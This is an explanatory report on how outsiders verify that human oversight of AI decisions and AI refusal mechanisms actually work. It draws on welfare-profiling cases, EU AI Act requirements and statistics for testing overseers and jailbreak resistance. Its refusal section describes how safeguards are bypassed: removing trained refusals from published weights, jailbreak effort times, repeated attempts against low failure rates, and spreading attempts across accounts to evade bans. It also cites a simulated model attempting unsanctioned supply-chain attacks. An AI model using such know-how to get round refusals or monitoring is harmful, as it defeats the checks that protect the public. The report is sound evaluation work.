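# Who checks that AI oversight and refusal mechanisms work

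## What are oversight and refusal mechanisms, and who might check them?

Human oversight mechanisms and refusal mechanisms are two common safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A human oversight mechanism lets a person understand, review, override or stop an AI system. A refusal mechanism makes an AI system decline a request, through its training, filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on what an account may do. Companies and public bodies often cite one or the other as their reason for calling a system safe. Verification means gathering evidence, independently of whoever makes such a claim, on whether it is true.

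At Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, caseworkers oversee a neural network that predicts how likely each jobseeker is to stay out of work for a long time. According to *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, the agency's page for jobseekers, the tool proposes one of three levels of support, the lowest of which leaves people to manage with digital services. A caseworker can depart from the proposal. Fredriksson and Rambjer note in *Prediction versus discretion* that the caseworker makes the final decision on who enters a programme, and that this choice involves a trade-off, because the people the tool identifies as being at highest risk may not be those a programme would help most.

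An example of a refusal mechanism working is a general-purpose chatbot replying that it cannot help when someone asks how to make a nerve agent at home. Usually no employee reads the request before the chatbot replies, so the company has to build any protection beforehand.

### The main forms of oversight

The Swedish caseworker provides approval before action, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Nothing happens until a person accepts or changes the output. Where decisions come too fast for that, a person can monitor the system while it acts and step in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop), as a remote supervisor of driverless cars might. In review afterwards, a person reads a sample of past decisions, or looks for patterns across thousands of them, and corrects the system, though often too late for the people already affected. A stop control halts the system altogether,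 but it helps only if somebody recognises in time that it is needed.

These forms can operate at different levels of one organisation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give hospital examples in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer may also order retraining in response to patient reports. The radiologist could do the job perfectly and still miss the decline, because no single scan would reveal it.

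Approval is especially hard to use with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks through many small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of delegating, but only reviewing overall patterns now and then would not be enough to protect, for example, a colleague's confidential results. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, and then inspect the logs and revise the rules. Their account is philosophical, so experiments would still have to test whether people can write such rules well enough.

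### The main forms of refusal

Training is the most basic refusal mechanism. The developer gives the model many examples of dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests, until it tends to decline them. The model may still answer an unusually worded request that it would refuse if worded plainly.

Filters are programs separate from the model, often smaller AI models, that inspect the user's message or the draft reply and block it if it appears dangerous. Account limits depend on who is asking and how often. A company may cap the number of requests, reserve sensitive functions for customers whose identity it has checked, or suspend an account after repeated attempts at misuse.

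The combination of mechanisms can differ between products built on the same model. A consumer chatbot may have filters that a business customer's version lacks. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, users can run it without the company's filters or an account. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and anyone able to train the copy further can change those. Testing a claim that "the model refuses" therefore requires knowing which product and route of access the claim covers.

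### Existence, use and effectiveness

People who call a mechanism a safeguard may mean that it exists, that staff or software use it as its designers intended, or that it prevents harm. The public usually cares about effectiveness, which is how well a mechanism prevents the harm it is meant to prevent. Effectiveness is also the hardest of the three to establish.

| Claim | A caseworker's override | A chatbot's refusal |
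|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | The software and the rules let the caseworker change the result | The company has trained the model to refuse, or installed a filter |
| It is used as designed | Caseworkers consider each recommendation and change some | The filter runs on every route by which users reach the model |
| It prevents harm | Fewer people get the wrong decision | Fewer people get dangerous help that they could use |

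Sometimes the claimed oversight does not exist. In Australia, a professional assessor interviews an older person who needs care at home, and algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority in the queue. The assessor cannot replace the result even when it seems clinically wrong, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of a 26 October 2026 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints investigator. A person therefore takes part in every assessment but lacks the power that the word "oversight" implies. The Ombudsman wants the law changed so that assessors can override mistakes, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The inquiry did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so it is still unknown how many results assessors should override.

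In Poland, an oversight mechanism existed and staff used it, but it did little to prevent harm. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each could get. The system was a simple scoring formula, not AI, but the caseworker had the same role as the Swedish one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed how it worked. The software took eight items from existing records, and the caseworker entered answers to sixteen more questions during an interview. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software added the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return", and multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients. It then compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended a profile. The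 caseworker made the final choice and had to give reasons only for disagreeing with the recommendation.

Caseworkers changed fewer than 4 per cent of the profiles. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* put the share at just under 1 per cent. According to the article, this was because staff mostly lacked time to consider each decision and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned why they hadn't followed the computer's advice. A low correction rate proves little by itself, since people would seldom need to correct a very accurate tool. Some caseworkers also steered the result by adjusting the answers they typed in, and the correction figures don't include these cases.

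They had good reason, however, to disagree with the formula more often. Polish law required help "appropriate" to each person's "needs", but internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to a quota, with 60 per cent of people in the middle profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry later changed the quota to 15–70–15, which by its own estimate would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had tested statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of getting a job. AlgorithmWatch reported that about 30 per cent of people, more than either quota allowed, were put in the third profile, which carried no right to any of the regular employment programmes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and capable of discrimination, with single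 mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile. Human review changed too few results to correct for a formula designed around a quota rather than people's needs.

Researchers can still test effectiveness by following what happens to people. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection, where agencies cannot visit every family reported to them. The researchers gave workers a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal into foster care, then linked child welfare files to hospital records. Access to the score reduced later hospital stays for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment, while the overall rate of investigation stayed constant. This is evidence about harm itself, which inspecting the software could not have provided. But comparing workers with and without the score measures only what the score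 added to human judgement. Measuring the workers' contribution would also require knowing how the score would have performed alone.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal statement that oversight must work and not merely exist. The Act distinguishes the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its strictest design rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 sets out what the system must make possible, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do, although the EU has postponed when these duties take effect.

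Under Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee. Measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them into the product or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

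- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt through a stop button or something similar

Deployers of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features must also have at least two competent people separately confirm a match before acting on it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

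Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Polish caseworkers, short of time and nervous of their supervisors, had formal authority but little support. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must cooperate with those authorities and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An investigator who arrives after the deployer has deleted the logs may be unable to reconstruct what the overseer saw.

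Neither article covers refusal mechanisms or specifies how many errors an overseer must catch. Without such a figure, compliance is hard to test, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but this doesn't show whether anyone would press the button in time. Watching overseers handle real or staged errors would show that, but it takes money and specialist skill, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Without concrete standards, they warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams already tend to point to an organisational chart when asked to document their oversight.

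### Five kinds of checker

Several sorts of outsider might look behind the chart. They differ in whom they answer to, when they act and what they can compel.

- An auditor examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, before release or at agreed intervals, and usually answers to the client that pays for the work. Its access normally comes from a contract, so it can rarely compel the client to hand over more than they agreed.
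- A regulator is a public authority, answerable to the government or legislature and subject to the courts, that may act before a product goes on sale, while it is in use or after a complaint. It has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties.
- An incident reviewer reconstructs why a particular failure happened, and so starts work only after something has gone wrong, answering to whoever ordered the inquiry. An official investigator may be able to demand records and testimony, while a consultant whom the company hires depends on the company's cooperation.
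- A legal review body is a court, tribunal or official legal reviewer that decides whether a system or its use is lawful, usually once somebody brings a case, and it answers to the law and often to a higher court. Courts can order the parties to produce evidence and can set aside an unlawful decision, whereas some official reviewers can only advise.
- An independent public reviewer, such as an ombudsman, a state audit office or a campaign group, stands outside both the operator and its regulator and reports to the public or to parliament, often after complaints. Some have a statutory right to see documents, but most can only recommend changes.

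An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company and can use its internal systems. The role resembles an auditor's, but with far closer access.

Most of these types were involved in the Polish case. The data protection authority criticised the system before its launch. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules, then published them. The Supreme Audit Office reviewed the results, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred the law to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, listed the personal data the system used. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that parliament could have fixed this by moving the list into the statute, without bringing the formula any closer to people's needs. The quota became known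 through internal papers that the ministry later chose to give to researchers.

### Why the operator's own tests are not enough

The operator, meaning the provider or deployer that runs the system and vouches for it, has to test first. It can try thousands of cases before release, see records that no outsider sees, and fix problems the same day it finds them. Outside checkers come in later and see less. Most of them depend on the operator's logs and test results, so an auditor would have nothing to examine if the operator had never tested its stop control.

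But the operator also chooses what to test, what counts as a pass and which results to publish, and it usually has money or reputation at stake. Even an honest operator can choose a bad test. The Polish ministry tried different versions of its formula on pilot data and judged each by how closely it reproduced the quota. An outsider who repeated those tests exactly would have confirmed the ministry's figures but missed the fault, which was using the quota as the measure. An operator may also misunderstand its own system. In Australia, the Ombudsman concluded, as Orange City Life reports, that the health department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" it had created.

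In-house evaluations can report unfavourable results. The Polish government's evaluation, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found that 44 per cent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Such evidence counts towards verification only if someone with no stake in the result can ask whether the test measured the right harm, see the results that the operator would rather leave out, and repeat enough of the work to confirm the figures.

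## How can one tell whether human overseers catch errors?

An outsider can check whether people oversee an AI system properly by working through a checklist of safeguards, or by watching the overseers handle cases whose right answers the outsider already knows. Langer and colleagues treat these methods as two ends of a range and expect compliance testing under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between them.

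### Checklists and tests

The sample checklist in Langer and colleagues restates Article 14 of the Act as items an auditor can tick off, such as whether somebody has made the overseer aware that people tend to overtrust AI. One could always add more items, such as ones about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check.

Researchers can test overseers by having them monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should, and replace bad decisions with accurate ones. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output, to see which helps overseers more. One study is rarely conclusive, and the organisation may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

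Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear pass to oversight that catches very few errors. Every Polish caseworker could override the profiling formula, for example, so the job centres would have passed a checklist item about overrides. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm a missed error could do.

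Existing guidance leans towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into specific verification activities and labels each one a control (a procedure, document or organisational safeguard) or a test (a measurement of how the system behaves). All seven activities under human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs exist. The activities under technical robustness, by contrast, include stress tests, deliberately injected faults and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but an assessor who followed it would not test the person supervising the system.

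### Measuring what an overseer catches

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring how well someone picks out a faint signal from background noise, called signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the signal is a wrong or unfair output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Together they give a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

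d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a standard normal score, which is how many standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve a point must be to have that proportion of the area to its left. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. Someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones rejects both equally often, which gives a d′ of 0. The better they can distinguish the two, the higher their d′.

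Suppose a benefits agency gives an overseer 1,000 AI recommendations. Testers have planted errors (seeded errors) in 50 of them and confirmed that the other 950 are correct.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All outputs | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.5. The override rate, meaning the share of all outputs that the overseer rejects, is 12.5%.

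A second overseer who reads nothing and rejects 12.5% of the outputs at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 6 of the 50 errors. This overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 12.5%, so d′ would be 0. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two overseers equally diligent.

Override rates are often the only figures available. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor cites this as a reason to doubt that the officers were exercising independent judgement. But as with the few corrections in Poland, the tool might have been right nearly every time. To distinguish these possibilities, the auditors would need to know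 how often officers agreed with the tool when it was wrong.

A good d′ does not guarantee that oversight reduces harm either. The first overseer in the example catches 30 errors but also rejects 95 correct outputs. If each rejection reversed a yes-or-no decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 115 (the 20 missed errors plus the 95 new ones). Oversight would then reduce harm only if a missed error did more than three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If each rejection instead sent the case to a colleague for review, the main downside would be the time the colleague spent.

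Overseers with the same d′ can also differ in how readily they reject outputs. A more suspicious person with a d′ of 1.5 might catch about 80% of errors while rejecting 25% of correct outputs. The EDPS recommends telling overseers which kind of mistake matters more in their job. A bank that blocks a legitimate payment annoys a customer, but a patient may die if a hospital misses her breast cancer.

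### How many errors to seed

Catching 30 of the 50 errors gives only an estimate of the overseer's true hit rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from about 46% to 72%, so the overseer might miss anywhere from about 28% to 54% of all errors. A colleague who caught 23 of the 50 might be just as good. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at about 8% to 12%, because it comes from 950 cases.

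Only more errors would narrow the range for the hit rate, not more correct cases, and halving its width takes four times as many errors. With 200 seeded errors and the same 60% hit rate, the range would be about 53% to 67%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side would take about 370 errors. If errors still made up 5% of the cases, the overseer would have to review about 7,400 cases, which at five minutes each would take more than fifteen 40-hour weeks.

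Several overseers can share the work, but their average result could hide one person who approves everything. To find out whether its staff miss more errors in disabled applicants' cases than in other cases, an agency would need enough seeded errors for each group. It could save time by seeding errors in a larger share of cases, but the test would then be less like the staff's normal work.

Testers could have experts recheck a random sample of real decisions instead of planting errors. This finds the errors that actually occur. But if the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten errors, far too few to reliably estimate what share of errors overseers catch.

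Airport security already uses seeded errors. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the threat. EDPS recommends this as a way to keep people alert, and the results can also show how often screeners spot the threats. Seeding is riskier in welfare or medicine, where an error that the overseer accepts could affect a real person. Testers would have to withdraw every planted error before anyone acted on it, or use invented or closed cases.

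### What experiments have found

Seeding works less well for discrimination, which often shows up only across many decisions. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, therefore looked at patterns of choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other details, and a "fair" version left those two out.

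Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version. The researchers told them which version they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

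They followed the advice surprisingly little. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Without any AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair version, and it turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic version, which strongly favoured men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than its opposite, automation bias. People often overrode the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides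 did not protect the applicants.

This was an online experiment with payments of a few euros, so it may not predict behaviour in a real bank. But the result is more troubling because the overseers had been warned about the generic system's bias and their choices still reflected it. On a checklist, that sort of awareness would count as a pass. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

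Automation bias shows up more clearly when a system's work looks convincing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's work was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, an error with no obvious sign. The study combines task results with records of where participants looked, what they did, how their bodies responded and what they reported afterwards. Participants were often highly confident when they missed silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. The group was small and all the tasks involved programming, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on overseers' own accounts of how well they are doing.

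It is useful to know how an overseer failed, because different failures need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Training may help someone who misreads a warning, but it can't help if the screen never displays one.

Professional expertise only partly protects overseers from being misled by an AI's errors. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Explanations are a popular aid to oversight, but they can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

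Radiologists gave the AI too much weight, while recruiters and bankers often ignored it, possibly because they doubted that software could judge people. They expressed this doubt when interviewed about the AI's ratings of applicants' interviews. There doesn't seem to be a single rate of automation bias that a tester could assume for every workplace.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), published before the AI Act became law, argued that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up his argument. If people cannot oversee algorithms effectively, requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, point to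 the human reviewer as the safeguard and escape blame for the harm.

The reviewer may then take the blame instead. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The law can give organisations another reason to add a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so people may lose those rights when an organisation adds a reviewer, however little the reviewer does.

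Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) share much of this worry, but argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work under four conditions, which EDPS adopts. Overseers need a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. If they are right, Green's objection applies only to workplaces that lack these conditions.

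The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be careless or biased. His proposal, which he calls institutionalised distrust, includes rotating people out of supervisory roles, having several people decide together, letting courts review the results, and publishing tests of how well overseers perform. Laux accepts that this would not make AI systems free of risk. The EDPS adds that the proposal might fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. This is a real concern because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study deferred to their employers.

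Walter (2023) recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Given the evidence that people are unreliable monitors, this would require an organisation to show that its own overseers are an exception.

The broadest evidence on whether human overseers might catch errors is Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues summarise. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations lost performance in tasks that involved making decisions and gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also lost performance where the AI was better than the people, and gained where it wasn't. This is awkward for oversight, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed the same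 irony in industrial automation in 1983, where operators had to check a machine that the company had installed because it did the job better than they did.

Still, beating both the person and the machine is a demanding standard, which Gaube and colleagues distinguish from the more modest goal of detecting errors. An overseer who catches a few disastrous mistakes could be worth having, even if rejecting some good outputs lowers average accuracy.

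Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms therefore looks too broad, because performance depends on the task and on whether the person or the algorithm has more information. His point about accountability is stronger. If nobody has measured what a reviewer catches, an agency can use the reviewer's presence as an excuse, even if the reviewer is good.

### Time, authority, training and workload

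The EDPS recommends regular external audits of the operators as well as the technology. These audits would check how much operators rely on the system, whether they see its output before forming their own view, whether the screen is clear, and whether the workplace encourages them to disagree.

The time a review needs depends on the judgement involved. Deciding whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. Social media moderators often have only seconds to assess a post that software has flagged. Time pressure also strengthens automation bias, because people stop looking for information that might contradict the computer.

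An overseer may have formal authority to override a system and still be afraid to use it, as the Polish caseworkers were. According to EDPS, some of their local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Training should include examples of the system getting things wrong. Research cited by the EDPS found that people who experience failures during training show less automation bias afterwards. Overseers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. An auditor can then measure automation bias directly by counting how often overseers abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Recording a decision first takes longer, so it suits work that is not urgent.

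When a system rarely fails, reviewers get bored and gradually stop paying attention. A second reviewer can help, especially if neither sees the other's decisions. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, and an output is rejected if either reviewer rejects it. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84% of errors and reject 19% of correct outputs. In practice the gain would usually be smaller, because errors that fool one person tend to fool the other.

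A tester can often measure how each condition affects the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by changing that condition.

| Condition | Typical checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The schedule allows a minimum number of minutes per case | Compare hit rates when overseers have more and less time |
| Authority | Written rules permit overrides | See whether overseers who privately identify an error also reject it officially |
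| Training | Staff have completed a course | Compare trained and untrained overseers on the same errors |
| Workload | There is a limit on cases per day | Compare the start and end of a shift, and periods when errors are common and rare |

### Where tests can mislead

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer. Testers can plant a wrong date of birth and know that it is wrong, but people disagree about which of two job applicants deserves an interview. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An overseer could therefore pass a test under one definition and fail it under another. Testers can publish the definition they chose, or limit the test to errors that everyone accepts as errors. Limiting the test is more reliable but leaves out many of the decisions that people most want overseen.

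Overseers who know that a test is under way may also try harder than usual. Seeding errors unpredictably over several months reduces this problem, since people can't keep up the extra effort for that long. But if seeded errors are much more common than real ones, overseers will learn to expect them and become more suspicious than usual. A tester who seeds only obvious errors will get a misleadingly high hit rate, as the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest.

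Results from one place may not hold in another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, argues that controlled experiments mostly involve artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their jobs. The share of errors that overseers catch in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how many they would catch in a welfare office. Even a test in that office covers only the staff, software and caseload at the time. The results should include the date and a description of those conditions, so that others can judge whether they still apply.

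### European standards

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to technical standards. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies prepare for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. A standard on human oversight could therefore determine whether providers need test results or only paperwork.

In spring 2025, Langer and colleagues listed two relevant drafts: a "Trustworthiness Framework" from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the international ISO/IEC 42105. In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues described the work of the joint European committee, JTC 21, as "ongoing". EDPS had called in September 2025 for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors. Such a measure would need at least a minimum hit rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a required number of test errors, all set according to the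 harm a missed error could cause.

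## How can one tell whether an AI system refuses what it should?

Testers check refusals much as they check human overseers, by presenting cases whose right answers they already know. But some people want a refusal mechanism to fail, and they can study it, try thousands of times and share what works. A good test therefore has to estimate both how the system treats ordinary requests and how long it resists someone trying to defeat it.

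### Two kinds of mistake

A system can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one. Testers have to measure both mistakes, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass a test that only measured compliance with harmful requests.

The share of all requests that a system refuses, like an overseer's override rate, is a poor measure of how often it answers harmful requests or refuses legitimate ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It answers 50 harmful requests and refuses 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are of legitimate requests. Its overall refusal rate is about 1.1%. If harmful requests became a hundred times as common, that rate would rise to about 10%, though the chatbot would be no better or worse at telling harmful requests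 from legitimate ones.

*Fortress*, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, tests both whether a model helps with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Experts wrote over 1,010 prompts that seek help with weapons, political violence or crime, and each has a harmless counterpart. A pair might consist of a request for a nerve agent recipe and a question about how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning. A panel of AI models grades the replies against criteria specific to each prompt to produce a risk score and an over-refusal score. Scale AI keeps some prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them. If the harmless prompts stay close to dangerous subjects, the over-refusal score probably overstates how often a model refuses everyday requests.

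Complying with a dangerous request also doesn't always lead to harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model may give wrong information, or information that a novice couldn't use.

### The model alone and the deployed system

A model's trained refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists training, filters, monitoring and sandboxing (confining the model to a closed computing environment). Evaluators can test the model alone to see what it would do if the other layers failed, or test the deployed system with every layer on to see what a member of the public could get out of it.

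Testing a model alone and testing it with its filter can give very different figures. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and a filter tested separately blocks 90% of harmful replies, multiplying the rates suggests that 1% of the requests will succeed. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss replies to the requests that fool the model. A disguised request may fool both, so testers need to measure the model and filter together.

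AISI often switches safeguards off for its tests. It disabled the filters on an OpenAI model for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) to see what the model would attempt without them. It also disabled the safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Neither study is evidence that the public product failed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers in cybersecurity and biology worked with models both with and without safety measures.

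Account monitoring is the hardest layer to test. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI found that creating a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system. That gives the company time to notice a suspicious user, but a test made up of single conversations would miss this protection.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which the company switched off account bans so that AISI could work faster. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the other safeguards, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that it would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. That inference is plausible, but the exercise could not test it with bans switched off, and an attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts.

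### Why results don't carry over

Even a test of the whole system covers only one configuration. AISI found that the effort needed to defeat safeguards varied by company, subject and route of access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker says getting past one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company that published only the biology result would make the model's safeguards look stronger overall than they are.

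Whether a model refuses what it should depends just as much on how people can access it. AISI notes that when a company publishes a model's weights, removing the trained refusals takes few resources, and the company can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. A business version that lets customers train the model further may have weaknesses that the consumer version doesn't.

Developers reuse test results between settings. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing power could change the risk. This saves work, but it means OpenAI itself decides when its product needs a new test.

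A newer model does not necessarily refuse more reliably. AISI found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attack, with differences in ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in two new models and had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a system's safeguards. Test results from the previous model, or from before the adjustment, would therefore have been out of date.

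### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends a system 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the system's true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A system that fails on more than about 1% of requests would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

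When a larger test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million such trials. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent. If the tester wrote only 10 requests and rephrased each one 30 times, the system might treat all the versions of a request alike. The test would then be worth little more than 10 trials, with an upper bound of about 26%. The requests must also resemble those the system will receive, and whoever grades the replies must be able to recognise a harmful one.

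A low failure rate may not stop a persistent user. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

### When people search for weaknesses

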